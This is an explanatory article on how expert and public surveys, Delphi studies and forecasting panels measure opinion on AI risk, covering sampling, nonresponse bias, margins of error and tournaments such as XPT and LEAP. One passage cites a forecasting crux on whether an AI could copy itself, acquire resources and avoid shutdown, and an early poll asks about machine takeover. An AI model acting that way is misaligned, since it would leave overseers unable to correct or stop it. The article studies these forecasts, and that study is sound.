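# Surveying expert and public opinion on AI: expert surveys, Delphi studies and online panels

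## What a survey of opinion on AI measures

Surveys of opinion on artificial intelligence ask people what they expect from AI, how they feel about it, or what they want governments and companies to do about it. Some surveys go to specialists. These include one-off questionnaires to researchers, standing panels of forecasters, and Delphi studies, in which experts answer in several rounds and see an anonymous summary of one another's answers before revising their own. Other surveys go to the general public, by telephone or online. Readers usually see the results as a single percentage, which depends on who was asked, who answered, how the questions were worded and how the researchers combined the answers.

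Expert and public surveys on AI can measure different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The experts estimated the probability of catastrophe from each risk, while the poll measured how many people were concerned about human survival, so the two results don't show that experts and the public agree about the same danger.

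The public and the experts answered different questions. The 73% is the share of people who were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%). The 18 of 24 is the number of risks for which the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10%, a level Saeri and colleagues chose as a convenient reference for comparing risks, without claiming it had special significance. Their definition of "catastrophe" included more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses, which falls far short of a threat to human survival. The experts also judged a set period, from late 2025 to late 2030, and assumed that nobody would add new safeguards against AI risks, while the public poll specified no period.

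### Forecasts, attitudes and preferences

The experts gave a forecast, which was a probability for an event or, in other surveys, a date. The 73% figure measures an attitude, which is a feeling or an evaluation such as worry, trust or approval. Unlike an attitude, a forecast can eventually be judged against what happens. A policy preference is a view about what somebody should do. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, for example, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development.

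People can combine these in almost any way. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be very concerned, given what is at stake. Someone who thinks extinction is nonsense may still want safety standards because of fraud. Even within the expert panel, forecasts and worries came apart. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth of the 24, though it ranked only twentieth on forecast severity. (Part of the gap may come from who answered: experts forecast severity only for risks in their own field, but everybody picked top concerns from the full list.)

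Some questions are hard to classify as forecasts or attitudes. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% said AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That is worded as a forecast, but it has no probability, deadline or definition of harm, so it is safer to read it as an attitude. Forecasts also tend to sound more certain when they are repeated. According to a footnote in the expert study, its values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". But the headline on the project's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry ≥10% probability" of catastrophic outcomes, as if the probability were a property of the risks.

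### From a population to a percentage

Every survey starts with a target population, meaning everyone whose opinion it is supposed to describe. Researchers then invite people from a sampling frame (a list, or a procedure such as dialling random numbers), collect answers from those who respond, and summarize the answers in a statistic. Each step can introduce a different error.

**Coverage error** comes from the gap between the target population and the frame. A telephone poll, for example, misses people without telephones. The gap can be much wider for experts, because nobody keeps a register of them. A 2009 survey sampled attendees of a conference devoted to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, notes that people who attend such a conference are probably highly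 selected for optimism about when AGI will arrive.

Polls of the public differ mainly in whether pollsters select the respondents or people volunteer. For the May 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), live interviewers called randomly dialled landlines and cell phones. Other pollsters use a probability-based panel, a standing group recruited by random selection, usually from postal addresses, and surveyed mostly online. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for pay. According to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), surveys without random selection may have errors twice as large, on average, as surveys with it.

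**Nonresponse error** arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who don't. The response rate, the share of those invited who complete the survey, is usually low. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, the estimated rate was 10%, and the author warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Sceptics can also decline to take part. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, refused, so the results leave out one of AI's best-known sceptics.

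A low response rate biases a survey's results if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. This is called nonresponse bias, and a small difference in willingness to answer is enough to cause it. Suppose exactly half of 10,000 researchers worry about AI, and 16.8% of the worried ones answer a survey, compared with 13.2% of the others. The survey would get 840 worried respondents and 660 unworried ones, so its estimate of the share who worry would be 56% instead of 50%. Inviting ten times as many researchers wouldn't reduce this error if they responded at the same rates.

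The standard correction is weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population figures. If too many college graduates answer, the pollster counts each of them slightly less. A census provides figures for age and education but not for how worried AI researchers are, so weighting can correct the imaginary survey above only to the extent that worry is correlated with traits that have already been counted.

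**Measurement error** is the gap between what respondents think and what their answers record. One well-known cause is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Another is a question that people read in different ways. Müller and Bostrom defined their target as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human", and one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had defined "most". A wording experiment can show how much such choices matter by giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question. Any difference between the halves beyond chance must come from the wording.

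The last type of error is **aggregation error**, which is less a mistake than a choice that readers rarely see. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, as the survey defined it. The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Nobody could pick a year before 2012, but the options ran to the year 5000. One person choosing 5000 adds about 17 years to the mean of 170 answers and hardly moves the median. The median seems the better summary here, but both averages leave out respondents who answered "never". For the question about a 90% chance, that removed 28 people, about one in six, all of them at the sceptical end.

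### What the margin of error leaves out

A published margin of error covers only sampling error: the difference that chance makes when a pollster interviews a random sample of a population and not all of it. For a share $p$ among $n$ respondents, the usual formula is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives about ±3 percentage points for 1,000 people and a share near one half. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, so careful pollsters widen the margin by the square root of a "design effect". The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) polled 1,320 American adults about AI in June and July. The bare formula gives ±2.7 points for that sample; with the design effect of 1.67, the centre reported ±3.48.

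The margin-of-error formula includes only sampling error. Quadrupling the number of respondents halves that error but doesn't fix a bad sampling frame or a confusing question, which is why sampling error is often the smallest part of the total error in a large survey. The Harvard Harris Poll (2025) of 2,413 registered voters has a margin of ±1.99 points, almost exactly what the formula alone gives. But the formula's main assumption is random sampling, and the poll's respondents came from opt-in panels, so the second decimal place is hard to take seriously.

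Election polls offer the best evidence of how much error a poll's stated margin leaves out, because they can be checked against real votes within weeks. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared 4,221 American polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what the stated margins implied. Polls of the same election shared a bias of about two points on average, which averaging more polls would not have removed. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, by Morris, used newer data and found that about 23% of 10,443 polls missed by more than their theoretical margin, when 5% should have.

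Doubling the stated margin is therefore a decent habit for American election polls. It is not a law, as *Survey statistics total margin of error II* (2026) explains with a result from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. Roughly, the true error is the textbook sampling error multiplied by

$$|\rho|\sqrt{N-n}$$

where $N$ is the size of the population, $n$ the number of respondents, and $\rho$ the correlation between answering the survey and holding the opinion in question. Random selection with full response keeps $\rho$ so close to zero that the multiplier stays near one. Without that protection it can be enormous. In the imaginary survey of 10,000 researchers, $\rho$ is only about 0.05, yet the multiplier is 4.6. A published margin would have said ±2.5 points, and the survey was wrong by six.

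### Why AI is a hard case

Polls about AI have all the problems of election polls and some of their own. Respondents' knowledge of the subject varies a great deal. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that asked when there would be an even chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2065 among AI researchers, 2061 among roboticists, and 2039 among people who had been reading an online article about a poker-playing program. Most people will also answer even if they know little about the subject. When the September poll asked Americans whether future AI could threaten human survival, 98% picked one of the four levels of concern. I doubt that anything like 98% had a settled view before they were asked.

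Survey results also depend on how the questions define AI. "AGI" has no fixed meaning, and Müller and Bostrom avoided it also because existing terms would have tied their questionnaire to particular camps. Even with a new term, researchers still have to choose what counts as reaching it. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) asked the 2009 conference attendees about several milestones, including three that could each be reported as "human-level AI". The even-chance date was 2030 for a machine that passes a third-grade school exam, 2040 for one that passes the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's), and 2045 for one that does research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

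Most AI forecasts can't be checked for years or decades, whereas an election poll can be checked within weeks. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was reasonable. If one of the 18 risks causes a catastrophe by 2030, a forecast of 10% may still have been reasonable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to reduce the delay by adding four questions about events due within about three years, such as the arrival of self-driving cars. The results give some idea of who forecasts well in the short run, but that skill may not carry over to forecasts thirty years ahead.

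### Early polls of AI experts

The oldest known poll of this kind dates from 1972, when sixty-seven British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to reach computing with adult human-level intelligence. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the results with almost no detail on method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it isn't clear whether Michie ran the poll. Müller and Bostrom reprint the answers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably head counts, with one person answering ten years, 17 twenty, 19 fifty and 25 longer. The median answer of fifty years pointed to 2022, as AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* observes. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" by machines called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. The next polls came decades later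 and were mostly small; the 2009 conference survey had 21 respondents. Larger surveys of authors at the main machine-learning conferences began in 2016, with 352 responses, and grew into the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Its organiser, AI Impacts, drew on two publication venues for the 2022 edition and six for 2023, with response rates of 17% and 15%. National polls have also appeared steadily since 2023. In the autumn of 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

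## Who counts as an AI expert, and which experts answer

No register of AI experts exists, so researchers usually find people to survey by looking for a visible sign of expertise, such as a published paper, a conference talk, a job or a membership. The choice of sign affects who is surveyed, and can therefore greatly affect the answers.

### Drawing up the list

ESPAI goes to people who recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 editions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Outsiders can check who qualifies, because publication is a matter of record. But the rule leaves out engineers who build AI systems without publishing, and most people who study AI's effects on law, jobs or war. It also includes beginners, such as students with one co-authored paper. The median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area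 of AI. ESPAI can therefore represent the views of active, publishing researchers. They know the technology well, though Grace and colleagues point out that they are not experts in forecasting.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used a broader list, drawn from the people who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a leading research meeting, to a summit on AI in finance and a conference on fairness and accountability, so the list includes engineers, ethicists and business speakers. It leaves out people who live outside the United States and specialists who don't speak or publish at conferences. The researchers found 8,377 people and had email addresses for 7,933 of them. Of those, 1,013 (about 13%) answered.

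Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because no census of AI experts exists to weight them to. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the study says the results represent only the experts who responded. The report still gives a margin of error of ±3.1 points, as if Pew had chosen the 1,013 respondents at random. The main source of doubt about the results is that 87% of the experts Pew contacted didn't answer.

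Officials and military officers who work on AI seldom publish at NeurIPS, so researchers who want their views may have to pick a panel by hand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 current and former civilian officials, military officers, and academic or technical specialists, most of whom a conference list would miss. The institute says 93% of them had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, so their answers shouldn't be read as the opinion of national security staff in general. The institute ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and also supported the work. The results of any hand-picked panel depend heavily on the organisers' idea of an expert, and readers can judge that idea only if the organisers publish how they chose people and how many declined.

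Researchers can also ask experts to recommend other experts, or post an open link and let people nominate themselves. This reaches specialists who aren't on any list, but people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. Researchers also can't calculate a response rate for an open link, because they don't know how many people saw it. ESPAI avoids these problems by writing to each author individually. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that a handful of people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received an invitation. If the survey had used an open link, they could have forwarded it to those colleagues.

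The easiest list to use is an existing one, such as an organisation's membership list. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), Brandt and Segal emailed members of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, and of a network of partner institutes abroad. They received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section, but give no response rate. Among those who described themselves, 84% were based in North America and only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science. The results can represent the views of engaged members of an American foreign policy network. In their summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal fairly call the respondents "foreign policy experts", but many readers will notice only "experts" and "AI".

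The age of the members also affected the result. Overall, 54% of respondents expected the most advanced AI to spread to dozens of developers rather than stay with two or three. But 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older, and only 32% of that group expected AI to stay concentrated, compared with 61% of people aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64. Among all respondents aged 35 to 64, about 57% expected concentration, so a younger membership would have reversed the overall result.

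An invitation list can select for opinions more directly. The Summit on Existential Security is a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). In February 2026 its organisers surveyed the attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. People rarely become leaders in this field unless they already think the danger is serious, so the list leaves out nearly all sceptics. Some attendees also answered after reading memos that argued for particular priorities. The survey is useful for learning what this community believes and where its members disagree, but not for learning what AI experts in general believe.

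### How ESPAI recruits its respondents

Of these surveys, ESPAI has the best-documented recruitment. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported the 2016 edition.

| Edition | Who received an invitation | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at the NIPS and ICML conferences in 2015 (1,634 people) | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS (the renamed NIPS) and ICML in 2021 | 738 | 17% |
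| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% |

For the 2023 edition, the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 1,607 didn't work. They then offered $50 to one pilot group of 5% and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 or an equivalent reward for the survey, which took a median of about 16 minutes. They also announced the survey in advance and sent several reminders.

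The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, to make it harder for people to choose whether to respond based on their views about risk. The opening screen of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) was just as neutral. But the 2023 emails linked to earlier editions and named some of the researchers and their institutions, so recipients could still have worked out that the survey covered risk.

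When its first 600 invitations produced very few completed interviews, Pew waited for the autumn term, rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic, and later added a $25 gift card. Emphasizing the topic may well bring in more responses, but it is likely to appeal most to people who already care about AI.

### What a low response rate can do

The possible damage from nonresponse follows from a short calculation. Let $r$ be the response rate, $R$ the share of respondents who hold some view, and $N$ the share of nonrespondents who hold it. The true share among everyone invited is $rR + (1-r)N$, but the survey reports $R$. Subtracting the true share from the reported one gives

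$$\text{bias} = (1-r)(R-N)$$

Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey respond, and 40% of respondents hold a view that only 20% of nonrespondents share. The bias is 0.85 × 20, or 17 percentage points. The survey result is 40% when the true figure is 23%.

At response rates this low, the bias depends mostly on how much respondents and nonrespondents differ in opinion. If they differ by 20 points, raising the response rate from 15% to 21% only reduces the bias from 17 points to about 16. Payments and reminders therefore help mainly when they bring in people with different views from those who would have answered anyway. Researchers know $r$ and $R$ but have to look for indirect evidence of $N$, because the nonrespondents never gave their opinions.

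### Critics and replies

ESPAI's figures on extinction have drawn criticism. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, with human extinction as the example. The obvious objection is that 85% of those invited didn't answer, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part.

Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that devotes much of its effort to existential risk. The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also pay for work on AI risk. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* criticised the 2022 edition for drawing on only two machine-learning conferences.

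When ESPAI expanded from two conferences to six, Grace and colleagues compared authors from the original venues with authors from the new ones. The groups differed by about three months on the date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This suggests that the choice among leading venues makes little difference, which is a good answer to the complaint about the two conferences, though the sample still leaves out experts who never publish.

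Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but suggested that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people should expect about 10%. A larger survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, had a rate of 4%. These comparisons are a fair defence of how the team ran the survey, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

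Grace's evidence on affiliation is weaker. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. The logos made no clear difference to the response rate, but a logo could attract worried researchers and put off sceptical ones, leaving the total unchanged. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment.

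As for the funders, she answers that money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of it went to respondents to reduce nonresponse bias. More reassuringly, the team preregistered the 2023 survey, meaning they filed their plan in advance, and later released the anonymized data. Those steps make it harder to adjust the analysis to suit a funder, although they don't show whether the team asked the right questions.

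Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI researchers said they were most worried about a threat to human existence. This is compatible with ESPAI's results, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can easily worry more about misinformation or misuse, which are already happening.

### What the bias tests can rule out

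Few people quit the 2023 survey partway through, which suggests that the questions about extinction did not drive sceptics away. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished, and on average 96% of the people who saw an opinion question answered it. The evidence is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% finished. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Part of that fall might be because fewer sceptics dropped out, though researchers may also have changed their minds.

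The team also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents from 2023. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond. These large differences seem to have had little effect on the extinction figures. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median, 5%, and senior researchers answered much like junior ones. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median of 10%, so their lower response rate probably reduced the level of concern in the overall results.

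A check like this can only detect bias linked to the traits it measures. The 2016 team made a similar comparison and found small differences, but acknowledged that they couldn't rule out bias from factors they hadn't measured. The most important unmeasured factor is opinion about AI itself.

Grace's best evidence comes from asking respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10% said "a great deal". Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample, while those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave 9%. So committed worriers didn't produce the 5% median. (A table in the journal paper shows a much larger gap on a related question, with 71% of the second group and 34% of the first giving extremely bad outcomes more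 than a 10% chance. Those numbers can't be squared with the 38% for the whole sample, unless almost nobody in between gave such an answer.)

This evidence is less informative about sceptics who did not respond. A researcher who finds the subject silly may have thought little about it, and may have recognized the survey and deleted the email. In 2024 Grace provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 did, and two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. She guesses that such motives might account for about 10% of nonrespondents, and considers even that unlikely.

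If 10% of nonrespondents refused for such reasons and would all have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, while the rest resembled the respondents, the formula would lower the 58% to 53%, still a majority. If the proportion were two in twelve, the figure would be just under half. Twelve people are far too few to estimate the proportion reliably, but one that small would be enough to remove the majority. The claim that most invited researchers would give at least a 5% chance fails if fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would do so. That is only nine points below the respondents' figure, and none of the tests can rule out a gap of that size.

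Even if only one in five nonrespondents would give extinction a 5% chance or more, about a quarter of all invited researchers would hold that view. Even if none of them would, the survey still found more than 1,500 published AI researchers who did. That is enough to support one of Grace's main conclusions, that it is wrong to say nobody working in AI is worried about extinction. The claim that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% or more is plausible but much less secure, because it depends on how nonrespondents would have answered. Grace suggests testing this more directly by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents answer differently.

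### How much the kind of expert matters

Nonresponse can't easily explain the gap between the AI experts Pew Research Center surveyed and the public. Pew found that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years. It also found that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. For everyone on the expert list to match the public's 17%, only about 11% of the nonrespondents could have expected a positive impact. It is hard to believe that experts who didn't respond were less optimistic about AI than the public.

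The exact figure of 56% is less certain, because it depends on the mix of experts. Among the men, 63% expected a positive impact, compared with 36% of the women. These figures imply that roughly a quarter of the respondents were women. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%. Answers also varied by employer. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. On some questions, experts and the public gave similar answers. For example, 56% of the experts and about six in ten of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far.

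AI researchers' forecasts have varied widely with where they studied. In the 2016 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia still expected faster progress, but their forecast was only 11 years earlier than everyone else's. A survey with a larger share of respondents from one group would therefore report a different date, even if individual forecasts stayed the same.

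The largest contrast is with people at the Summit on Existential Security, whose median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The closest ESPAI question, from 2023, asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within the next 100 years, and the median answer was 5%.

The choice of respondents probably explains much of this fivefold difference, but not necessarily all of it. The summit's question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and didn't say that the disempowerment had to be severe. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The attendees also answered more than two years later, after much progress in AI. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033, compared with 2047 in ESPAI for machines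 that can do every task. But the summit defined AGI as a system that could automate more than 90% of jobs, which is easier to achieve.

A comparison within ESPAI avoids these problems, because everyone answered in the same month and the same questions went to random groups. Researchers who had thought most about the subject gave 9%, and those who had thought least gave 5%. It isn't clear whether thinking about AI risk makes people more worried or worried people think about it more. Either way, having thought "a lot" about the subject is a much weaker filter than being invited to a summit on existential security.

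## Forecasting panels and tournaments

Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey spent a median of about 16 minutes on it and got the same reward whatever they answered. Forecasting tournaments and panels usually require more of participants. Organisers write questions that later events can settle, pay participants partly for accuracy, ask them to explain their answers in writing, and put the same questions to comparison groups. Panels also survey the same people repeatedly, so organisers can distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who responded.

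The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has run two of the best-known projects of this kind: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held in 2022, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025. Both compare experts with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence agencies. That tournament dealt with geopolitics over short periods, so a good record in it is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting AI, especially as far ahead as 2100.

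### Questions that events can settle

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, which set out in advance what counts as a yes and by what date. In mid-2026, for example, LEAP asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this order, which many people would call a restriction, didn't meet the criteria because Anthropic had already released the models.

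Once a question resolves, the organisers can score the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability $p$ that someone gave and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-o)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that then happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event didn't happen, the score is 0.49. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

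A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Under one such rule, where lower scores are better, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming to be certain that the event will happen would raise the expected score to 0.30, because there is a 30% chance of the worst possible score, 1. LEAP uses proper scoring rules to award its accuracy prizes.

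### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Williams, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute's series page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, has the two numbers the wrong way round. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, each team could read another team's forecasts and reasons.

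The organisers couldn't base payments on accuracy alone, because some forecasts can't be scored until 2100. They also rewarded participants for writing persuasive reasons and for predicting what other participants would say. The idea behind the second reward is that people who understand the range of opinion may also judge the risk itself well. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody can yet test it on long-range questions.

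| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The AI figures come from the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The second and third rows are easy to confuse. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's own research director recalled 6% and 1% as the figures for AI.

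The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody has tested that suggestion, but losing half of the experts could have biased the results considerably.

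Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for their existing beliefs when no result will soon embarrass them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how much risk other people saw. However, those participants would also have made such forecasts if they sincerely thought the danger would arrive late and suddenly.

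Participants who commented on the announcement gave more practical explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Another had never had a productive argument in slow comment threads and wanted to set up calls. If they are right, a smaller group with more time and live conversation should come closer to agreement.

### Eight weeks on one disagreement

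The institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, partly on video calls.

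The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate contributed little even to that fall. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

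This bears on whether thinking about AI risk makes people more worried, which ESPAI couldn't settle. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and finished with almost exactly the same view. Lack of effort or understanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Karger said in the 2024 interview that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. But the organisers picked these people because they disagreed strongly, so the result may not apply to researchers with weaker opinions.

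Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

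The expected change was so small partly because the sceptics thought such a finding unlikely. According to Karger, they gave it about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Weighted by its probability, that tenfold increase adds less than 0.01 percentage points. People can therefore agree that an event would be alarming without expecting their forecasts to converge soon.

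The groups were much closer on the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction and huge falls in population or well-being. The groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

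This disagreement reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, so the concerned group may have trusted these arguments because of the position they were defending, not because they generally prefer such arguments. The project can't distinguish between these explanations because it only asked about AI.

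### A monthly panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. About once a month, panellists get five or six questions on a theme such as science, robotics or security. For most quantities they give a median and a range, so the organisers can separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty and disagreement contributed about equally to the spread of expert forecasts.

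At launch, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The organisers wanted the kind of people policymakers consult. They drew up lists of highly cited researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, staff of leading AI companies and research staff at think tanks. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and let invited experts recommend colleagues. The panel is much broader than ESPAI, which surveys published AI researchers, but it favours prominent people.

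The full lists contained 4,013 people, of whom 280 completed a survey. (The other 59 experts presumably came mostly through recommendations.) If everyone on the lists received an invitation, the response rate was about 7%, roughly half of ESPAI's in 2023. But LEAP could check for bias on a trait much more closely related to opinion than age or citations are. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the initial lists but 28% of respondents, which suggests that they were more than twice as likely as others to take part. Employees of top AI labs were underrepresented, making up 18% of the lists and 8% of respondents.

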